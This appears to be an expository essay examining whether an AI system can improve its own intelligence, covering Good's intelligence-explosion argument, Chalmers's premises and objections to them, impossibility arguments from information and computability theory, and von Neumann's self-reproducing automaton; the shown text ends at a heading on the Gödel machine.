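# Whether an Intelligence Can Raise Its Own Intelligence: Thresholds, Bootstrapping and Capability Bands

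## The question and its terms

In recursive self-improvement, a machine makes itself, or a successor, more capable, and so becomes better at making the next improvement. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about it since the early days of computing. They disagree about whether a machine could do it without help from people, how capable the machine would have to be to begin, and how far and how fast the process would go.

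The best-known argument on the subject is a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

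The first step is fairly strong. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people ought to be able to improve on it. Even this is a little hasty, because Good compared the machine with one clever man, whereas a large team with decades of accumulated tools would presumably have built it, and a team is harder to outdo than one engineer. The later steps need two further assumptions, that each new machine is better at *designing* and that improvements don't become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them. Good argued for neither. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the original passage only implies that the process repeats.

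The argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses every human, and leaves open whether a weaker machine could reach that point alone. Good seems to have expected people to bring machines to that level. He wrote that until the first ultraintelligent machine arrived, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines working very closely together. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no calculation to support this guess, which also relies on engineers to make the improvement.

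In an earlier lecture for IBM's research centre, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good said the explosion would begin once someone designed a machine that was "good enough", but he did not say how good that was. The phrase suggests what may be called a starting threshold, the capability below which a system's unaided attempts to improve itself fail or make it worse. John von Neumann had already proposed a related threshold for machines that build other machines.

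### Learning, practice and redesign

Self-improvement can mean several different things, which a chess program can illustrate. If the program adds a new opening to its stored library, it has learned a fact. It may win games with that opening, though Good thought that beating a grandmaster with a stored trap would be a hollow victory and suggested shuffling the starting pieces to prevent it. If the program instead plays a million games against itself and adjusts the numbers it uses to value a position, it becomes better at the task, including in positions it has never stored. Or it might rewrite the routine it uses to search through possible moves, and so change its own design.

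None of this makes the program better at rewriting search routines, because playing chess and writing software are different skills. A system gets better at changing itself only if its changes improve the abilities it uses to make them. Good's argument depends on this kind of improvement, because a machine that only knew more or played better would be no better at design than before.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted software into three levels by how deeply it alters itself. At the lowest level, self-modification, a program changes its code without improving it. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their code with each copy so that antivirus software fails to recognize them, but their behavior stays the same. At the second level, weak self-improvement, a program gets better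 at its job without changing its underlying method, as when a phone keyboard adapts its suggestions to its owner. These gains tend to come early and then dwindle, because the easiest improvements are made first.

Strong or recursive self-improvement, the highest level, repeatedly replaces the method itself, with each version better than the last at producing the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind in 2015, so the everyday example comes from a machine shop. The shop uses its lathe to cut the parts for a more precise lathe, then uses the new one to make a lathe that is even more precise.

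Writers disagree about how much to build into the definition of recursive self-improvement. In Yampolskiy's ideal case, the process escapes diminishing returns and the improvements grow larger over time. Ord uses the term far more loosely, for any feedback from AI into AI research, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. Yampolskiy's version makes it true by definition that the process continues, which is one of the things we need to find out. Ord's is so broad that it includes a programmer using a slightly better coding assistant. A definition between the two is more useful. Self-improvement is a change that a system makes to itself or its successor and that raises capability. It is recursive if it also raises the ability to make further improvements, whether or not the process lasts.

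Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000. In a mailing-list exchange, *strong and weakly self improving processes* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he defended a distinction from his earlier work between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing stock of material, as human brains have worked on human culture. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the stock also make the improver more intelligent.

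Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, doubted that there was any real difference. People became better thinkers, for example, by inventing the axiomatic method and passing it on through language. Baum also argued that a mind with a simple, fixed top layer could gain just as much from improving the layers underneath. Yudkowsky answered that a whole mind can work on improving itself, whichever layer the improvements affect. He added that culture teaches people to use a brain they did not build and cannot rebuild, for example to make its neurons run a million times faster.

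Baum is surely right that a person who has learned to test hypotheses is a better inventor than one who has not, so the improver in human culture has not stayed quite constant. Yudkowsky establishes in reply that self-improvement can differ in depth, since a system that can change its own hardware and basic algorithms has more to change than one that can change only its habits. This difference is important, but it is a matter of degree.

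### What counts as "itself"

The lathe did not improve itself, because machinists used it to make the improvements. Whether the shop improved itself depends on whether the machinists count as part of it. Every claim that an AI system improves itself raises the same difficulty. Outside help is anything an improvement needs from beyond the system's boundary, so the phrase "without outside help" has no meaning until one says where that boundary is.

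The narrowest boundary includes only a single model, the file of numbers that training produces. It excludes the text the model learned from, the tests that separate right answers from wrong ones, the engineers, and the computers the model needs to run. A somewhat wider boundary also includes the scaffold, the program around a language model that prompts it, gives it tools and combines its outputs. A model that rewrites its scaffold has changed part of itself under the wider boundary, but only its surroundings under the narrower one.

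The system that improves itself can also be defined as a whole laboratory, including its staff, computers and budget. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that improves its own tools in a closed process. Under this definition, an AI company improves itself when it uses its present model to help build the next one, as does any toolmaker that uses its tools to make better ones.

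The intelligence in question can be defined to include not just a laboratory but all of civilization. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* points out that new tools come from an enormous collection of existing tools, which they then join. Civilization has routinely improved itself without outside help, since only nature is outside it. Humanity with all its equipment can therefore plainly raise its own intelligence, but it is much less clear whether one model on one computer can. Two people who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers if they disagree about what to count as part of the intelligence.

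The kind of improvement also affects how wide the boundary has to be. Ord lists feedback loops through which AI might contribute to better AI. A system might modify its scaffold, adjust its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), make its successor's training cheaper or more effective, design better chips, or develop new ways of manufacturing them. Rewriting a scaffold requires little more than a computer and some way of telling whether the result is better. New manufacturing processes require factories and suppliers, and a system that relies on other people's factories has not improved unaided.

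New hardware is also hard to classify. Good supposed that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Yampolskiy would not count that as recursive. He argued that extra memory helps almost any program but does not make it better at improving itself; for that, the system would have to engineer a faster *type* of memory. But a program that does research can run more experiments on a bigger computer, so the distinction is not sharp. If the machine buys memory that someone else made, it is still getting outside help, unless the system is defined to include the whole economy.

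Yampolskiy also distinguished direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes, from indirect forms, such as a team of human scientists and AI programs. Computer scientists who use ever better software to build better AI are an indirect case, but he was reluctant to call this self-improvement because the scientists themselves do not change.

The boundary of the "self" is also unclear over time. After enough rewrites, little of the original code may remain, and Yampolskiy asked what "self" could then refer to. He suggested thinking of the system as trying to create a different system that serves the same goals better. Building a successor therefore counts as self-improvement. Good's argument applies whether the better machine is an altered version of the old one or a new one built beside it.

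### The choice of scale

To say that a system has become more intelligent, we need a way to compare it with its earlier version. This is easy enough for a program with one job, which improves if it does that job faster, with less memory, or with fewer mistakes. But a general system, as Yampolskiy notes, may gain in one area and lose in another, making it unclear whether the new version is an improvement. The usual workaround is to measure capability, meaning what a system can do across a stated set of tasks.

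The AI researcher François Chollet disputes that capability is the right thing to measure. He holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, or its capability per unit of data, computing and built-in knowledge. On that view, a system that taught itself a thousand tasks by brute force would have gained a great deal of capability and perhaps no intelligence. Ord, who discusses Chollet's position, thinks a further problem has had much less attention. Even if everyone agreed on how to *rank* systems, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranks.

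His example is chess, which people sometimes cite as a field in which AI has improved only linearly, by a roughly steady number of Elo points a year. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. With the usual constants, and ignoring draws, a player who is D points ahead has odds of winning of 10^(D/400) to 1.

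Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points every year. After four years it leads by 400 points, and its odds of winning are 10 to 1. The odds rise to 100 to 1 after eight years and 1,000 to 1 after twelve. Over the same period, its share of games won rises from 50% to about 91%, 99% and 99.9%. The same progress therefore looks linear in points, exponential in odds, and nearly stalled in share of games won.

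Ord thinks it is unclear which description of chess is best, or whether there is a fact of the matter. This is a problem for claims about self-improvement, because whether each round brings a bigger or smaller gain than the one before can depend entirely on the units. Some conclusions still hold when the units change. For instance, taking logarithms cannot turn a gain into a loss, and if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

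### Can it start, does it continue, and how fast does it go?

Good's word "explosion" covers three claims that can be true or false separately: that self-improvement can begin, that it keeps going, and that it is quick.

A compiler shows how self-improvement can start and then stall. Compilers translate what programmers write into instructions for a machine, and an optimizing compiler also makes the result run faster. Because it is itself a program, it can optimize its own code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The figures are only illustrative, but the reason for the stall is general. The compiler now does the same work faster, but it has gained no new methods of optimization.

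Speed is a separate matter, and depends partly on generation time, which is how long one full turn of the feedback loop takes, from making an improvement to using it to make the next. Ord estimates that this ranges from seconds for redesigning a scaffold, to months for finding better ways to train a model, to decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique. A loop that takes seconds may stop producing improvements within the hour, while one that takes decades may continue for centuries.

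Of the three claims, only the one about speed needs a numerical scale. To tell whether self-improvement can start, we only need to rank the new version against the old one on the stated tasks. Ranking each later version in the same way shows whether improvement continues or stops below a second barrier after some range of capability. Speed has to be measured in numbers, so two careful people using different scales can look at the same record and disagree about whether it shows a steady climb or an explosion.

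The other two claims presuppose that self-improvement can start, which Good took for granted. Fifty years later, Yampolskiy still called this the fundamental open problem of the field: whether a system of *any* capability can deliberately invent one more capable, and therefore more complex, than itself.

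## Whether a system can make something more capable than itself

Several arguments aim to show that no system, however capable, can make something more capable than itself. John Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) notes that the idea of a machine that could learn and improve itself indefinitely has been dismissed as the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build one had failed for half a century. These failures are weak evidence that the task is impossible, since one would also expect them if it were merely hard, whereas a proof of impossibility would settle the matter.

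### Whether a maker must already have what it makes

The oldest of these arguments has nothing to do with computers. Descartes held that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. A similar principle about ability can be put this way:

1. Everything a machine can do, it owes to its maker.
2. Nobody can give what they do not have.
3. Therefore no machine can do more than its maker can.

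It is false as a general principle that a system cannot make something more capable than itself, since people who cannot lift ten tons build cranes that can. The principle sounds more plausible for intellectual ability, because a programmer has to write the instructions the machine follows. Chess was the natural test, and Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) raised the possibility that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program, though the designer could easily weaken its play.

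W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued in his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* that a machine can do so if it has a source of variety and a way to select from it. The machine draws moves from a random source, plays them, and keeps the ones that lead to wins. Its designer has to know the rules and be able to tell who won, but does not have to know which moves are good. The first premise is false because much of the machine's skill comes from the games it has played.

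Programs that learned by playing against themselves have since proved Ashby right. The mathematician Norbert Wiener observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that game-playing machines judge positions by incomplete rules of thumb, as good but limited human players do, rather than working out every line of play to the end. Practice can improve these rules. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, began with only the rules and random moves. Within a day of self-play it was stronger than the best existing chess programs, and therefore far stronger than any of its designers.

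These programs refute the principle, but their self-improvement was not recursive. People wrote AlphaZero's learning procedure, which stayed the same throughout training, and the rules of chess determined who won each game.

Evolution is a more extreme case, because it began with no intelligence at all. Natural selection worked on random variations in simple organisms and eventually produced people who design machines. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentaries on his case for an intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's concern that this may have taken a lot of luck. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, we could only find ourselves on one of them. We can therefore infer from our existence that evolution can produce intelligence, but little about how easily it does so. Chalmers agrees with them that the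 separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is some evidence that it is not extraordinarily hard.

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) states the principle more formally. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve it after all. This contradicts the supposition, so no rewriting can help.

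The proof is flawed because the meaning of "can solve" changes partway through. A woman who knows no Russian cannot read a Russian novel today, but she can learn the language and read the novel in three years. By the proof's reasoning, she could read Russian all along and the lessons added nothing. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this reasoning to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. Even if we credit the first program with everything its descendants do, the later program solves in a minute what the earlier one could not solve in a year, which is a gain in capability on any useful measure.

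Yampolskiy also mentions an analogy with perpetual motion, which suggests that if intelligence is a resource like energy, a system cannot produce more of it than it started with. But physicists have tested the conservation of energy for well over a century, and nobody has found a similar law for capability. A programmer can replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one without slowing down any other program.

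### The information argument

A more technical argument concerns information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no shorter way to specify them than to list them.

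Now suppose that a program p, running without any input, prints another program q. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on p or q. The proof is short. To print q, one can take the shortest program that prints p and add a fixed instruction to run the result, and c is the length of that addition. So no closed program can build a successor whose complexity exceeds its own by more than a constant.

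Repeating the process adds little. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, that the information gained over n generations grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Anyone who has the first program can find the nth by running the chain and counting, so the only extra information needed is n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. A million generations of self-improvement would therefore add roughly 20 bits.

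The mathematics is sound, but the argument also depends on the premise that a more capable program must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity, and that premise is false. A program a few pages long can work backward from every possible checkmate and print a table of the best move in every chess position with five pieces or fewer, which covers billions of positions. Because the program is enough to produce the table, the table's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly higher than the program's. Yet a player who has the table can find a perfect move at once, while a player who has only the program must wait for it to finish. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time, which greatly affects what a system can do in practice.

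A program's complexity also doesn't depend on whether the information in it is useful. Adding a million random bits to a program raises its complexity by about a million bits without making it more capable. A better program can even be simpler. A program that predicts a cannonball's path from ten thousand stored measurements is longer than one that contains the equation of a parabola, and is probably worse at predicting the next shot.

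*Complexity and Intelligence* addresses a subtler version based on the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. A related proof shows that a solver can handle every program up to a certain size only if that size is no greater than the solver's own complexity plus a constant. This doesn't mean that a system must become more complex to get better at mathematics, because the proof only sets an upper limit on what the system can solve. Yudkowsky thinks a real solver would fall far below that limit, and he would be astonished to see a machine with 500 internal states solve the problem for every machine with up to 50. A solver that far below the limit could improve a great deal before the limit affected it.

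His most vivid example is a simulated universe. A program of perhaps 400 bits might specify simple laws of physics and run them for an immense time, until life evolved, developed science and built a civilization far beyond ours. Strictly speaking, the whole civilization would still have a complexity of about 400 bits. Specifying one particular human brain would take far more bits, but nobody would conclude that the person was better at mathematics than the civilization.

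The bound does express something true about facts that a system has not observed. If someone tosses a coin in a closed room, a program outside cannot work out how it landed, and cannot build a successor that knows either. The remedy is for the program, or its successor, to look. When a program takes in data d from the world, the inequality becomes

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c

and the right-hand side can grow as long as the data keep coming. A system that reads books, runs experiments or watches a chess opponent is therefore free of the original limit. Ashby's random source would also get around it, though game programs do not need this escape. They can draw their "random" moves from a short formula, which adds almost nothing to their complexity, and still learn to beat the people who wrote them. A lack of fresh data causes trouble of a different sort for language models that train on their own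 output, whose errors can build up from round to round.

### Computational classes and limits of proof

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that a series of machines beginning with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence, a level far beyond human intelligence. Computer scientists sort machines into classes by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers belong to the class of Turing machines, which Bringsjord calls M2. A machine in the higher class M3 could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem. As Chalmers reports the argument, AI systems start out in M2, and a machine in M2 can never create one in M3.

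The conclusion follows only if a level far beyond human intelligence requires a machine in M3. Chalmers replies that intelligence, as people ordinarily understand it, is not a matter of computational class. If humans are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that anyone is near the top of the range of intelligence possible within M2. The weakest and strongest chess programs are both in M2, and the strongest already plays far better than any human.

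Chalmers also thinks a machine in M2 might be able to create one in M3. The theorem covers only machines limited to their internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an ordinary computer with robot arms might assemble a device that uses them, much as a person can build a radio without being able to receive radio waves. Whether any such processes exist is unknown, but the argument for superintelligence does not depend on them.

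As a fallback, Bringsjord argued that humans are in M3 while AI can never leave M2, so AI cannot even reach the human level. Chalmers sees little evidence that humans are in M3. Even if they were, some natural process in the brain would presumably be responsible, and engineers might learn to use it in a machine.

Other theorems limit what a program can prove about its successor. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behavior, such as always playing perfect chess. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful, consistent mathematical system cannot prove its own soundness, so a program may be unable to prove that a successor with the same rules of reasoning will reason correctly. Yampolskiy lists both as obstacles but notes that Rice's theorem need not hinder a designer who builds a program for a specific purpose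 instead of picking one at random.

These results rule out certain kinds of guarantee, but engineers seldom have such guarantees anyway. They test most new versions of software rather than proving them better. Testing can miss errors that do no immediate harm, and Yampolskiy worries that such errors could accumulate over many generations, as mutations do, until the system misjudges its own successors or breaks down. This could well stop a particular system, but engineers can try to prevent it, since no theorem makes it unavoidable.

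### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

The failure of these objections leaves it open whether a system ever will improve itself. Chalmers tried in 2010 to argue that one will, by turning Good's paragraph into explicit premises. In his notation, AI is a system of human-level intelligence and AI+ is a system of greater than human intelligence. AI++ is a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

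1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line, including the conclusion, applies only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other such systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to go ahead.

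Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain appears to be a machine, and that engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He also appeals to evolution, but relies on it less because of doubts like Shulman and Bostrom's.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not an extendible method, since parents cannot have more intelligent children by trying harder. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying an ordinary brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since researchers can change the learning algorithm or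 train the system for longer. The premise requires only that human-level AI come from an extendible method, or lead to one, and that people have not already reached the limit of what that method can do. This seems likely enough, but it leaves open whether the AI could extend the method without people.

The intelligence explosion occurs in the third premise. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its maker AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can make a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each later system can do the same, intelligence rises by at least δ every generation and eventually reaches any given level. If δ is a ratio instead, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

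The argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, each gain can be smaller than the last. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on forever, the total gain is only about 21%. Whether the gains shrink also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as it does with chess ratings. Chalmers accepts this and asks only for a measure that fits our ordinary sense of who is more intelligent.

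His evidence for the thesis is fairly thin. He suggests that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example is that Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person invented nothing important. But Turing built on other mathematicians' work, and one exceptional man is little evidence of what happens generation after generation. The comparison is also about the value of the thing designed, while the thesis is about its *intelligence*.

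A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that exposes the weak point in the argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and every pupil has a human brain. A defender of Good can answer that AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the thing that does the thinking. That removes one obvious ceiling, but it does not show that better designers produce proportionally better systems.

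Chalmers also considers whether a search for better designs could get stuck because every small change to the current design makes it worse, even though much better designs exist. He thinks this is unlikely, because there are so many ways to vary a mind and an intelligent designer can jump to a very different design that looks promising. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem was less hopeful. He held that each step up requires richer means than one already has.

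### The objection from computational hardness

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that an endless series of improvements can still approach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that his argument excludes this, because each step has to be at least δ. This is logically correct, but McDermott can still ask why anyone should believe that steps of that size will always be available. Chalmers grants that one can question this, and says he has no knockdown argument.

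McDermott added an objection from computational complexity. In a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), he argued that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a computer can easily check whether a delivery route through a hundred cities is shorter than a given length, but nobody knows a method that finds such a route quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, and McDermott's theorem applies, Chalmers's second premise loses its support.

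The theorem, however, uses a much more demanding definition of an extendible method. McDermott required the program produced at each step to solve every problem in a certain class in polynomial time, the kind of bound that defines P. A system can be more intelligent than its predecessor without meeting this requirement. It is an improvement if it plans better routes between the cities that companies actually serve, even if there are some arrangements of cities that neither can solve. Existing programs find routes through thousands of cities at most a few percent longer than the shortest possible, which no person could do by hand.

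In his published reply, Chalmers also says that the argument needs an extendible method only for the step from AI to AI+, and that a small, finite extension is enough for this. He does not expect any single method to lead all the way to AI++, because more intelligent systems should come up with new methods. The argument therefore does not need a method that can be extended without limit, but it depends even more on the proportionality thesis, which has to guarantee that the new methods will be found.

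Computational hardness could still slow progress. If the time needed to find the best route doubles with each added city, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. A self-improving system might meet many problems of this kind and gain little on them from a large increase in power. This is a reason to expect diminishing returns on some tasks, but the system could still improve at all of them.

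Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for some class of systems in which each member can build a better member, over enough generations to reach AI++. In principle, the process could begin with a system far below human level if that system were good at improving itself. He regards humans as the clearest case of a system that can build something more intelligent than itself, and is not sure that any less intelligent system could. He regretted that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

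No known law of logic, computation or physics forbids a system from making something more capable than itself, and in evolution and self-play, less capable things give rise to more capable ones. But Chalmers's argument rests on the assumption that a particular system can build a better designer than itself, and establishing that would require examining the system.

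## Von Neumann's critical size and the role of self-description

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann examined an imaginary machine that builds other machines. He began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other.

Living things routinely produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over time their descendants have become more complicated. Our distant ancestors were too simple to have contained any description of a human being. Machines, however, seem bound to make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it must hold a complete plan of the product and also have the equipment to carry out the plan. By this reasoning, if one machine built a second, which built a third, each would be simpler than the one before.

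Von Neumann used "complication" to mean the difficulty and intricacy of what an object can do, which is close to capability. He admitted that the notion was vague. He resolved the contradiction by supposing that the two observations apply to machines of different sizes. Machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complicated, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

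Von Neumann thought the threshold would appear even if you just counted parts, and he guessed that it lay in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. The number depends on what counts as a part. If a whole animal counted as one, the threshold would be tiny, but only because the parts could already do everything that needed explaining.

### The self-reproducing automaton

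Von Neumann pictured his machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts, such as girders, switches, artificial muscles, and devices that weld or cut. He left the question of fuel for later. The machine carries a tape made from a chain of girders, in which a link with a side piece stands for 1 and a link without one stands for 0. The tape for a machine X, written φ(X), encodes instructions for building X.

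The constructor, A, follows the instructions on any tape and builds the machine they describe. The copier, B, duplicates any tape piece by piece, whatever the instructions mean. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off and handles what they produce.

Now suppose that the tape describes these same components, so that the whole system is A + B + C with the tape φ(A + B + C). It reproduces in three steps:

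1. C switches on B, which turns the tape into two identical tapes.
2. C switches on A, which builds a new A + B + C and uses up one of the tapes.
3. C fastens the remaining tape to the new machine and releases it.

The offspring is a complete A + B + C with its own φ(A + B + C), so it can reproduce in the same way. The parent has lost its tape, but this is easy to fix. In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, B makes three copies and the parent keeps one.

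The machine avoids an infinite regress by using the tape twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. If the tape had to describe the whole system, including itself, it would need to contain a description of the tape, which would contain a description of that description, and so on. The tape would also be too short to hold its own description. In a later version, von Neumann's machine occupies squares on a grid, and the tape lists the state of every square, with commas between the entries, so the description is longer than what it describes. A machine that fills a block of 100 by 100 squares needs a tape at least 20,012 squares long. The tape therefore describes only A, B and C, and the copier makes the offspring's tape directly from the original. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they decode to make proteins and copy when they divide.

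Copying the machine directly would be harder than copying the tape that describes it, because the tape is a single line and stays still. The machine's parts connect in every direction, so a copier could easily lose track of them, and a working machine may react to the copier's probing and change before the copy is finished.

The same arrangement explains inheritance. Suppose the machine also has a device D that does some useful job, and the tape describes A + B + C + D. If an accident alters D itself, the offspring still gets the original D, because A builds it from the tape. If the accident alters the part of the tape that describes D, the offspring gets a different device, D′. It also gets a copy of the altered tape, so its descendants will have D′ too. An accident in the part that describes A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. Von Neumann noticed that this closely resembles mutation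 in nature, where a random change is most often harmful but occasionally survives and passes to later generations.

### What the automaton proves

The design copies itself without loss and passes on variations, which refutes the idea that a machine can make only simpler machines. It can even build something more complicated than itself. If a machine A + B + C carries the tape φ(A + B + C + D), its offspring will include a device D that the parent lacks.

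In that case, the plan for D was already on the parent's tape, so the parent and its tape together contained as much information as the offspring. A new plan has to come from a change to the tape, and nothing in the design ensures that such a change is an improvement. Von Neumann asked separately whether machines could progress from less efficient to more efficient types, and said that an answer would first need a clear definition of efficiency. He thought that machines competing for space might undergo natural selection, but he died in 1957 before working this out, so the "explosive" growth above the critical size was a conjecture.

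His claim about machines *below* the critical size faces a more serious objection. Arthur Burks, who edited and completed the work, described a grid in which each cell is either on or off, and a cell turns on if any of its neighbors is on. A single "on" cell then copies itself across the whole grid. Nothing on the grid can be smaller than that cell, yet its copies are no simpler than it is. Von Neumann was aware of the problem. He noted that a growing crystal also reproduces itself in a sense, and suggested counting a system as self-reproducing only if it can pass on mutations.

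*John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, by the artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin, traces later attempts to exclude such trivial cases. Burks required a self-reproducing machine to also be a general-purpose computer. In 1973 Gabor Herman met this requirement by putting a general-purpose computer into a cell that spreads like a crystal, and his cells were still simpler than von Neumann's. Christopher Langton proposed in 1984 that genuine self-reproduction involves copying a description and separately decoding it, as von Neumann's machine does. But Langton's own invention, a small loop of cells on a grid, also passes this test. Instructions circulate around the loop and make it grow an arm, which bends around and closes into a second loop with the same instructions. The loops keep multiplying, but later ones gain no new abilities.

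The loop shows that lossless copying, even from a description, is not enough for improvement. Von Neumann's machine also has a constructor that accepts any tape, which McMullin considers the real achievement. It creates a family of machines, from simple to arbitrarily complicated, in which every member can reproduce and changes to the tape lead from one member to another. Simple machines can therefore give rise to more complicated ones, but the design gives no reason to expect that they will. McMullin calls self-reproduction necessary but not sufficient for Darwinian selection.

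Copying is hardly an obstacle for software. A computer can duplicate a file of many billions of numbers without an error, and any change to the file appears in every later copy. An AI system can therefore easily preserve any improvement it finds.

### Turing's atomic pile

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He compared minds with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, which has another kind of threshold. A neutron that enters the pile splits an atom, which releases more neutrons. In a small pile, most of them escape and the disturbance dies away. Above the critical size, each split causes more than one further split on average (physicists call this average the multiplication factor), and the reaction grows.

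Turing thought that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea given to them produces on average less than one idea in return. A few are "super-critical", and a single idea may lead them to a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him clearly sub-critical. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical, and admitted that he had given no convincing argument that it could.

The comparison shows how two nearly identical systems can behave very differently if one is just below the threshold and the other just above it. But Turing counted ideas without considering whether they were any good, so a person who derived ten false theories from each false theory would be super-critical. In his description, the mind also stays the same as it produces ideas. This makes the process weakly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense, unless some of the ideas are about how to think better.

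### Programs that contain their own description

A program can use von Neumann's method to print its own text. The method also works in English:

Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction will write it out again in full. The quoted words serve as the tape. The reader both follows the phrase and copies it.

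Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace both such programs and von Neumann's automaton to a theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any mechanical procedure that takes a program and always returns a program. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is some program e for which

φₑ = φ_f(e)

where φₑ now means the function that e computes, or what output it gives for each input. In other words, e and f(e) behave alike.

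In practice, the theorem lets a programmer write a program as if it already had its own complete text. The program might, for example, count the characters in its code, or run the code for a thousand steps and record what happens. The theorem guarantees that such a program exists and that nobody has to supply the text from outside.

This gives a program access to its own description, but not a way to improve it. The theorem also sets a small limit on improvement. An automatic improver f that works on every program must leave at least one program's answers unchanged, although it may make that program faster. This does not rule out self-improvement, which needs an improver to work on only one succession of programs.

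### The Gödel machine

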